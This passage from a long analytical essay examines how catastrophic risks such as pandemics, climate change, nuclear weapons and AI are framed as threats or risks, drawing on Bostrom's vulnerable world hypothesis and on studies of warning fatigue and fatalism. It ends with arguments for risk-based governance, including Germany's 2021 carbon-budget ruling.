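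*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the parts of securitization: an actor who declares a threat, the threat itself, the thing to be saved, an audience that accepts or rejects the claim, and exceptional measures. Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown had all of them. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London forecast that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. A week later, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the country on television to stay at home to protect the health service and save lives. Most people complied. Ministers brought in the lockdown rules without waiting for a vote, and Parliament passed a separate emergency act in under a week.

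Under this theory, an issue is securitised once the audience is convinced, whether or not the danger is real. *Climate emergency and securitization politics* (Albert, 2022) explains that politicians, military officers, defence experts and intelligence agencies are the most likely to convince people, though Buzan and his co-authors thought this power to convince was "never absolute". Forecasters rarely have it themselves. For example, only ministers could close the schools in response to a figure that Ferguson's team published.

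### Threats and risks

Most long-run forecasts fit this model badly because they don't describe an enemy or an imminent attack. The political scientist Olaf Corry addressed this problem in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) by distinguishing threats from risks. A threat, in his sense, would cause harm directly, like a missile on a launch pad. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible later, such as poor safety in laboratories that store dangerous viruses. He called presenting an issue as a risk "riskification".

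Threats and risks call for different responses. A government defends itself against a threat, perhaps in secret and outside the usual rules. It manages a risk with precautions, safety margins and long-term changes to whatever it wants to protect. Inspecting laboratories, for example, needs an ordinary law and a budget, which sounds much safer for democracy than a state of emergency.

But unlike a threat, the conditions for harm rarely end. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes. The United States made removing shoes compulsory at airport checkpoints in 2006 and dropped the rule only in 2025. Keeping it for 19 years required no declaration of emergency, because somebody might always try again. Risk also has no obvious boundary, since almost any research, publication or purchase could be a condition for some future disaster. Officials can therefore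 keep finding new things to control without doing anything that looks exceptional.

### Securing humanity

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears wanted governments to take dangers to humanity as seriously as they take national defence. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy that puts human survival first and covers dangers of human origin that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Sears used "existential security" to mean a framework for making policy, whereas Ord uses it for a condition that humanity should reach.

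Sears compared it with two existing frameworks. National security protects one state, sometimes with nuclear weapons that endanger everybody else. "Human security", which the UN promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger, disease and violence. Sears thought neither was designed for threats to the whole species. He used Wæver's theory to recommend securitisation, although Wæver had generally preferred to keep issues within normal politics.

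Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with making explicit what other researchers had left vague, then question each step of his argument. Tom Hobson worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. Hobson and Corry point out that people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have often excluded others, such as those they called savages. Like Swyngedouw, they also object that talk of one endangered humanity hides inequalities.

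They also doubt that security can be moved from the state to the planet without carrying over the state's habits. The modern idea of national security took shape around 1940, particularly in the United States, and came with secrecy, sovereign decision and a division between "us" and "them". They fear that, at worst, "a global security elite" would pursue existential security within existing international hierarchies.

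A vote in the UN Security Council shows that governments take this possibility seriously. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. Twelve of the 15 members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it and India also voted against. India argued that the resolution would let a few states, many of them large historical emitters, decide matters that belonged in the UN climate talks, where every country has a seat. As major producers or users of fossil fuels, Russia and India both had other interests in the result, but India's point about who would decide was still fair.

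Hobson and Corry don't show that any government has used existential security in this way. They describe a danger and leave open whether collective emergency measures might also be necessary. They are therefore best read as demanding that anyone who proposes to protect humanity say who will exercise power and who can stop them.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom went much further than Sears in describing what protection might require. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

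His main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery, a ban on nuclear physics would probably fail, because other scientists would rediscover the method or somebody would leak it. Sooner or later a few people would destroy cities for money, out of hatred or just to see what happened.

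The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
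- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that these few number more than one person in a million. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose that each of them tries once to set off a world-destroying device, and that the police stop 99.99 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the police stop every one is

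0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45 percent,

so at least one attempt would probably succeed. To keep the chance of any success to 1 percent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. No existing police force comes close to that.

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom also mentions locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 percent chance that they will attempt to destroy a city. If that estimate were accurate, someone just above the threshold would be almost 99 percent likely to be innocent.

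Policing within states would not be enough if one state refused to take part. Bostrom writes that, faced with a biological black ball, a state that rejected the necessary controls on grounds of privacy or freedom would be "a delinquent member of the international community". The other part of his solution is therefore global governance strong enough to compel states.

### How far Bostrom endorses it

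Bostrom calls all this a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He gives no overall verdict and leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some biological laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

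Hobson and Corry are therefore unfair to call the paper an "uncritical embrace" of security thinking. But Bostrom's caution doesn't remove the difficulty, because he says the surveillance system would need to be in place before a threat appears, perhaps on standby. A scientist might publish a dangerous result one week and a blogger might explain how to use it the next, which could leave the authorities only hours or days to react. In Anderson's terms this is pre-emption. The lockdown followed a forecast about a virus that was already spreading, and most of its powers expired. Bostrom's system would have to exist before anyone knew which danger it was for, and it could never safely be dismantled.

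He admits that such a system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control ready for someone to use. One possible safeguard is to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can operate it. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might be less dangerous than one that frightened governments rushed through in a crisis. That is plausible, but a government could use the same argument to justify acquiring almost any power early.

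### The risk a world government would add

A world government would have what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never be able to try anything better. This is the main objection in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, which argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall. States have killed enormous numbers of people within their own borders, and a state charged with watching everyone would have strong reasons to crush dissent. When a reader replied that Bostrom already acknowledges such dangers, the author partly agreed. The essay also proposes faster and broader research as an alternative form of protection. This might produce a defence, such as a better vaccine, before a new weapon appears or soon after, though it would help only if the defence arrived in time.

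The objection is an example of response risk, the danger that measures taken against a catastrophe will themselves do grave harm. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have drawn attention to this danger. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that a black ball devastates civilisation this century, and that worldwide surveillance would prevent four-fifths of such disasters. The surveillance would then remove four percentage points of risk. If a permanent world tyranny would be as bad as the devastation, the surveillance does more harm than good if it adds more than four percentage points to the risk of such a tyranny.

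By Bostrom's own standards, a permanent tyranny would be worse than the "devastation" he wants to prevent. He defines devastation as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people, a horrifying loss, but survivors might recover from it. A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by his 2002 definition. He deliberately chose a threshold below extinction because he thinks people would reasonably accept great restrictions to prevent lesser disasters too. But this means he could be recommending a risk of permanent loss to avoid a temporary one. Bostrom doesn't estimate the probability of devastation or of tyranny, and it's hard to see how anyone could do so with much confidence.

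### What climate emergencies have done

Climate policy offers a partial test, because thousands of public bodies have formally declared a climate emergency. McHugh, Lemos and Morrison, in *Risk?* (2021), report that 1,488 jurisdictions in 30 countries had done so by May 2020. Albert reports 2,252 jurisdictions, including 18 national governments, in 39 countries by August 2022.

Most of these declarations gave officials no new powers. Britain's House of Commons approved one in May 2019 without a vote, and it had no legal force. Albert cites research finding that declarations led at best to gradual rather than transformative plans. A strict follower of the Copenhagen School would call this a failed securitisation. Oels (2012) had already described climate change that way, having found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. She also thought that some of the influence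 ran from climate science to security agencies, which had adopted its modelling and risk analysis.

In 2021, James Patterson of Utrecht University and five colleagues reviewed research on the political effects of emergency language. They found that the effects can be helpful or harmful, according to Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies*. A declaration may focus public attention or leave people too frightened or guilty to act. It may give campaigners a platform but also energise their opponents. Governments may decide faster, but lose the time to find a workable solution or protect people's rights. They may also treat the symptoms and then hurry back to normal. The team thought that strong democracies ran much less risk than polarised or authoritarian countries.

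On the most serious charge, the review's co-author Linda Westman told Newswise that governments had sometimes used states of emergency for oppression and violence, but that the team had "found no evidence of this in relation to climate emergencies so far". That was reassuring but not conclusive, because many of the declarations were only two or three years old and symbolic declarations give a government little power to abuse.

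Later events suggest that the risk may have come instead from the state's response to climate protest. In 2022 and 2023, after Britain had declared a climate emergency, Parliament gave the police more power over disruptive protests, partly in response to activists who demanded action on the emergency. Ministers defended the new laws as protection against disruption, not against climate change. In July 2024 a court sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, to five years in prison for conspiring to block the motorway around London. An appeal court later cut the sentence to four years.

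In the United States, campaigners urged President Biden to declare a national climate emergency, which would have given him legal powers over matters such as oil exports, but he never did. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration used it to speed up permits for fossil-fuel projects. He cited inadequate energy supplies and high prices rather than any risk to humanity, so a president evidently doesn't need a forecast of extinction to use emergency powers.

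Some supporters of declaring a climate emergency want a more democratic kind of exceptional politics. Albert borrows the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas's idea of a "politics of the extraordinary", in which organised citizens change basic institutions instead of handing power to a ruler. He accepts that speed, justice and democratic participation would sometimes conflict, and that such periods can end in repression. McHugh and her co-authors expect some politicians to deny the emergency, some to see only a risk to manage, some to treat the emergency as a threat and others to treat it as an opportunity. Nobody can predict from the word "emergency" alone which group will prevail.

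### How Americans talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the languages of threat and risk in American discussion of artificial intelligence. They selected 25 "speech acts", such as official documents, expert statements and news articles, from government bodies, technical organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat" and "regulation", and counted how often the codes occurred together.

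In the texts, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" seven times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, and after adjusting for that, its link with regulation was roughly three times as strong. Some government bodies named adversaries and called for urgent action, while others discussed underlying causes and regulation. Technical organisations more often presented AI as a danger to all humanity, a wider kind of securitisation that scholars call "macrosecuritisation".

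Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing AI as a risk leads to more lasting and cooperative policy than fighting it as a threat. That may be right, but word counts from 25 American texts can't show which policies last. Mild language can also accompany unusual powers. They class President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as mainly risk-based, yet it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

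### Apocalyptic language and weak treaties

Talk of catastrophe may even encourage modest measures on weapons. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study on the website of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares debates about nuclear weapons with those about military AI. It finds that two themes common to both, "exceptionalism" and "control", increasingly favour risk management and non-proliferation over disarmament or preventive bans. This may be because governments want to keep weapons they think are uniquely powerful, and have less reason to give them up if they believe they can control them.

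Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* gives a more hopeful reading of the same history, in which fear of nuclear catastrophe won public support for arms control. It also cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after a campaign about their catastrophic effects on people.

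Both readings have some support. Fear of catastrophe helped to produce agreements banning weapons, but it didn't make the most dangerous states comply. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons programme.

### Dangers that never became urgent

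Sears came to worry more about governments that do too little. The day before he died in March 2023, he presented a paper on why states fail to securitise existential threats, according to the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Lewis-Jones (2025) examines this failure in the case of nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*.

Covid-19 shows that an official alarm can fail to persuade its audience. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared an international public health emergency, the strongest warning its rules then allowed. Many governments did little until March, and an independent review panel later called February a "lost month". The alarm had legal standing and was correct, but most leaders outside Asia acted only when hospitals in northern Italy began to fill. Those leaders used emergency powers too late, and a more persuasive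 warning might have made their lockdowns shorter or less strict.

During the Cold War, by contrast, both superpowers accepted the threat of nuclear annihilation and still failed to remove it, as Bostrom points out. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side saw the other government as the immediate threat, and this securitisation at the national level prevented securitisation of the nuclear danger at the global level.

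Bostrom takes this as evidence that the world needs a global authority able to enforce an agreement. The record since then is more mixed than he allows. Treaties and national decisions have cut the number of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 without a world government. But the remaining warheads could still cause a global catastrophe, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

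## What do repeated warnings do to public attention, trust and hope?

A warning that doesn't persuade ministers to act may still change how the public thinks. Critics of catastrophic-risk forecasts expect four kinds of harm, but often don't distinguish between them. Warnings about a remote catastrophe might distract people from harms already under way. Repeated warnings of disasters that don't happen might tire people until they ignore the next one. Frightening forecasts might convince people that nothing can be done. And people who keep hearing about one catastrophe might find it harder to imagine any other future.

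Warning fatigue and fatalism call for different remedies. A forecaster who fears that the public is tired of alarms has a reason to warn less often. If the problem is fatalism, she can keep warning but should also tell people what they can do about the risk.

### Distraction

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment). Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, then tested whether such talk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

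In each experiment, one group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so the items would differ in content but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points.

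The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it, finding a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction that was indistinguishable from zero. Respondents thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

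This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds, but it can't show what years of such headlines do. Respondents also didn't have to choose between the two dangers, since they could rate both nine out of ten. Hoes worded the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

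Foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time, so they have to choose which risks to work on. The critics' charge that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms is mostly about such institutions, and a survey of individuals can't settle it. The public record is mixed. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with harm to society. But President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that same week, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Nobody knows what either agenda would have contained without the warnings of extinction. To find out, researchers would have to track grants, staff and committee time over several years and compare institutions that took up the warnings with similar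 ones that didn't.

### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

A message could leave other concerns intact just because it makes little impression. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

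Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth.

The team had a stake in the answer. Two of the four worked for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others worked for a campaign agency and a think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were not hostile to the extinction message. But Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, and the paper recommends campaigning on them.

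The forced-choice method also limits what the result can show, because it only ranks the messages, so one has to come last even if they all work well. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it did not measure actions such as signing a petition or writing to a politician. People are also not always good at predicting what would move them.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with what they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for AI. They think *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, succeeded in moving the public because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, the difficulty lies less in the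 subject of extinction than in the lack of any memory to which people can relate the danger.

The ranking makes mass distraction look less likely, because a message that moves so few people probably doesn't draw much attention away from other issues. It provides little evidence about officials and donors, who may find extinction more compelling than the public does.

### Fatigue after false alarms

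The best evidence on fatigue comes from American tornado warnings. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Its false-alarm ratio is

false alarms / (false alarms + hits),

and for tornadoes it is about 75 percent. Because the ratio differs from place to place, researchers can check whether people in areas with more false alarms protect themselves less.

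Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal. Casualty figures don't show, however, whether the victims had ignored a warning.

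For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within about a month of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, and completed 804 interviews about what people had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. The team estimated that each ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter. They urged caution about the results. The response rate was only 11 percent, and the sample overrepresented women and older people.

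Almost two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50 percent in most of the areas. How common people thought false alarms were also didn't predict what they did. If false alarms make people less responsive to warnings, they apparently do so without people realizing how frequent they are, and Trainor and colleagues concede that their causal explanation is incomplete.

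Trust may partly explain how people respond to repeated warnings. In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who perceived more errors in warnings tended to trust the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust tended to report a weaker response to future warnings, although the survey measured only hypothetical responses.

Other research contradicts this. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The study drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, about five times as many as Trainor's team interviewed. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods, which Trainor's team reviewed, also found no effect. False alarms may weaken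 the response to tornado warnings, but the evidence doesn't support treating this as a general rule.

### From tornadoes to extinction

A family under a tornado warning learns within the hour whether the tornado came, and may hear another warning that season. People cannot judge extinction warnings this way, because as long as anyone is alive to check, no warning will have been followed by extinction. The false-alarm ratio will be 100 percent whether or not the warnings were sound.

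Even an excellent warning system will mostly produce false alarms if the possible loss is very large. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. A forecaster who warns at 2 percent is right to do so, but nothing will happen 98 times out of 100.

Forecasters can reduce the damage by stating the probability. The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people are more likely to trust and follow warnings about snow and icy roads when these include a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Someone told that an asteroid has a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth has less reason to feel deceived when it misses than someone told by a campaign slogan that the world has a fixed number of months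 left, with no probability given.

Tornado studies concern households, which lose half an hour in the basement if a warning is wrong. Acting on most catastrophic-risk forecasts requires governments to spend money, and governments can tire of warnings too. In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new influenza that turned out to be mild, and critics ridiculed the health minister for the waste. Over the next decade the state let its stock of surgical masks fall from around a billion to little more than 100 million, and it was short of masks when Covid-19 arrived. Embarrassment about 2009 was probably one reason for the fall, but masks had also expired and the state had made employers responsible for some stocks, so it is hard to say how much fatigue contributed.

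### Fatalism

The most quoted figures on despair come from a 2021 survey in *The Lancet Planetary Health* by Caroline Hickman and colleagues. They questioned 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75 percent said the future was frightening, and 56 percent agreed that humanity was doomed.

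These numbers show widespread distress, but not that forecasts caused it or that the respondents had given up. Hickman's team asked people to accept or reject the statement about doom, and some may have accepted it to say that things are very bad. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was failing to respond. The campaign group Avaaz, which has an interest in the subject, paid for the survey. The school strikers belonged to the same generation, and many of them would presumably have given the same answers even though they were still protesting.

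An experiment can separate the effect of a message from everything else that makes people gloomy. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text. The treatment closest to a catastrophe warning described the consequences of climate change in a way meant to arouse negative emotions.

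The treatment made participants 12.1 percent more willing to share a climate message on social media, the largest gain in the study. But it reduced support for climate policies among people who were unconvinced or only moderately convinced about climate change. It also appeared to reduce effort on a task in which participants searched up to eight pages of numbers and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

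The experiment doesn't establish that fatalism explains this result. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not report any measure of hopelessness, and no treatment increased tree planting. The treatments that reduced it were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. The result does show that a frightening message can spread widely without making anyone work harder.

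Frightening messages are more persuasive when people can do something about the danger. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of 27,372 people and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average recipient scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could protect themselves, and the team found no conditions in which fear backfired. But an earlier review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that messages that aroused strong fear and gave people little sense of control produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial.

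Most of this research is about health. A smoker can stop smoking and a patient can book a scan, but no individual can do much about nuclear war. Long-run forecasts therefore tend to combine great danger with little control, the combination that worried Witte and Allen. When Christopher Murray presented the Lancet Commission's findings, he insisted that humanity can still act. That was sensible on this evidence, although actions open to humanity as a whole are not necessarily ones an individual can take.

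Belief that the end is near doesn't depend on forecasters either. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times. Of these, 51 percent called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62 percent of other Americans. Religion and party loyalty probably explain much of that gap. Still, the survey suggests that people who expect the world to end don't necessarily worry more than others about the dangers scientists say could end it.

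### Which futures can people imagine?

The fourth possible harm, a narrowing of the public's imagination, matters most to critics who say that forecasts close the future. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts objected that the familiar stories about AI were polarised and came from science fiction. One pointed out that vivid accounts of superintelligence are easy to talk about but not necessarily the best guide to where the greatest risk lies. These are informed opinions, and the interviews did not measure the public's imagination.

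None of the studies above measures it either. They record worry, perceived risk, willingness to share, support for policies and whether people took shelter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which tested 17 more strategies, also measured information sharing and action in daily life. Hickman's team came closest by asking whether humanity is doomed, but someone who says no may have only one other future in mind or may have many.

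This matters because a campaign could narrow the range of policies people can imagine and still succeed on the usual measures. If it left people more worried, readier to share its message and more supportive of its policy, but unable to think of any other policy that might work, every score in the experiments above would improve.

### An experiment on narrowing

Researchers could test for this directly by randomly assigning people to four groups and sending each an article a week for eight weeks:

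- A control group reads about subjects that have nothing to do with catastrophe.
- A second group reads about one danger, with a single probability of catastrophe by 2100.
- A third reads about the same danger, with the probability under each of three policies.
- A fourth gets the single probability and descriptions of several very different societies that escaped the danger.

All the articles should take the same time to read, so that tiredness isn't mistaken for an effect of their content, as it may have been in the tree-planting task.

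Afterwards, participants would have ten minutes to describe as many different futures for their country in 2070 as they could. Coders who didn't know what each participant had read would count the futures that differed in substance, such as in who governs or how people earn a living. Participants would then see twenty ready-made futures and say whether each is physically possible, whether voters could bring it about, and whether it would be acceptable. These questions need separate answers because a forecast might leave readers believing that a future is physically possible while convincing them that nobody could choose it. A few questions about hopelessness and present harms would help distinguish a narrower view of the future from fatalism and distraction.

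The effects would probably be small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs about

15.7 / *d*² people.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require 1,570 people in each group, or 6,280 altogether. If 30 percent dropped out over the eight weeks, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,000, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

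If critics are right, people who read the single probability should describe fewer futures than the control group and think fewer of them open to choice. If this didn't happen among those who read about several policies or several societies, the problem would be how forecasters present the danger rather than the warning itself. Some narrowing would be no loss, because people who learn of a real danger ought to stop expecting a future in which everyone safely ignores it. The researchers would therefore have to list beforehand which of the twenty futures the forecast gives good reason to doubt, and look for losses among the rest.

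Eight weeks of articles can't reproduce a childhood full of warnings. Members of the public also don't choose the scenarios in a national risk register. A smaller version of the study could recruit officials who do that kind of work, because a future they fail to imagine is much less likely to reach a minister. With 400 officials in two groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

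## Can risk-based governance be justified against these criticisms?

British officials planned for the wrong pandemic, climate modellers settled moral questions by choosing a discount rate, and a terrorist suspect was held in Belmarsh prison partly because of a pair of boots. These cases don't show that governments should stop assessing catastrophic risks, since ignoring a danger can do as much harm as exaggerating it. Defenders of risk-based governance have five main arguments, and some justify much more of it than others.

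### Catastrophe closes more futures than prevention

Bostrom and Ord defend prevention as a way to keep humanity's options open, since extinction is permanent while a later parliament can repeal a safety law. Critics can accept this and still object that the losses from prevention are certain and begin now, while the catastrophe may never come. Those who lose most have often had little say, like the families whose land the Garrison Dam flooded.

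The argument holds against this objection only for some policies. As the calculation with a hundred futures showed, prevention keeps more futures open only if it permanently rules out fewer than it can be expected to save. The argument therefore favours measures people can undo, such as inspecting laboratories, and gives little support to a permanent system of world surveillance.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion without counting futures or lives. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought there is a duty to ensure that humanity continues, and compared it to the claim that a newborn baby makes on any adult nearby. He didn't derive this duty from the rights of future people, because people who don't yet exist have no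 rights. In his view, a person may gamble with her own life, but nobody may risk humanity's existence to make things better. When experts disagree about a technology that could threaten that existence, Jonas wanted governments to give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one.

Because Jonas doesn't multiply lives by probabilities, his view doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future. But a rule that disregards probability can forbid too much. Research on deflecting asteroids might save humanity from an impact, but it might also teach somebody to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Catastrophe could follow whether or not the research is done, so the rule can't be used to choose between the two until someone asks which catastrophe is more likely.

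Someone also has to decide what counts as "genuine" human life, and Jonas even considered whether a well-meaning autocracy could impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy. His own principle counts against that idea, because a tyranny that nobody could remove would also be a gamble with genuine human life.

### Every policy already contains a forecast

As Karger argued, officials rely on forecasts even when they don't state them. Suppose that a pandemic would cost a country £500 billion, and that spending £1 billion a year on preparation would halve the loss. The spending is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a pandemic is above

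1 / 250 = 0.4 percent.

A finance minister who refuses to fund a measure meant to halve the losses from a severe pandemic is acting as if the chance of one were too low to justify the cost. The British risk register implies a chance of about 1 to 5.6 percent a year, so members of parliament could ask the minister whether he believes that estimate or a lower one. He might have a good answer, for example that the measure wouldn't halve the losses, but he would have to give it.

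Critics reply that an official number can hide an assumption better than giving no number, because people argue with a minister's hunch but may defer to a figure from a model without learning which discount rate or scenario produced it. This is a fair point, so forecasters should publish their assumptions along with the result, though they have reason to withhold some details, such as how to make a virus more contagious. They don't need a number for everything. The RAND team told Congress a good deal about AI risk while declining to give a probability.

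### A carbon budget in court

Published forecasts can also help citizens challenge a government. Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall at least 55 percent below their 1990 level by 2030, and set yearly emission limits until then. For later years, it only required the government to set limits by ordinance in 2025. Several groups complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, including many young people, residents of German islands, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal.

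Their case relied on a chain of estimates, which the judges set out in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an official expert body, started from the IPCC's global carbon budgets and took a limit of 1.75°C with a two-in-three chance of meeting it. It gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1 percent of world population, which came to 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The Act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, and carbon dioxide makes up about 88 percent of German emissions:

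7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 billion tonnes, leaving 6.7 − 6.2 = 0.5 billion.

At the emission levels expected for 2031, the remainder would barely last another year.

The government answered that the estimates were too uncertain to support any conclusion. The judges agreed the uncertainty was considerable. For the climate's response to emissions alone, the IPCC allowed for an error of 400 billion tonnes in either direction, nearly as much as its budget of 420 billion for 1.5°C. The court therefore refused to treat 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact legal limit, and it let the 2030 target stand. But the true budget could as easily be smaller as larger. The judges held that where harm may be irreversible, lawmakers must take account of sufficiently reliable warnings, even without certainty.

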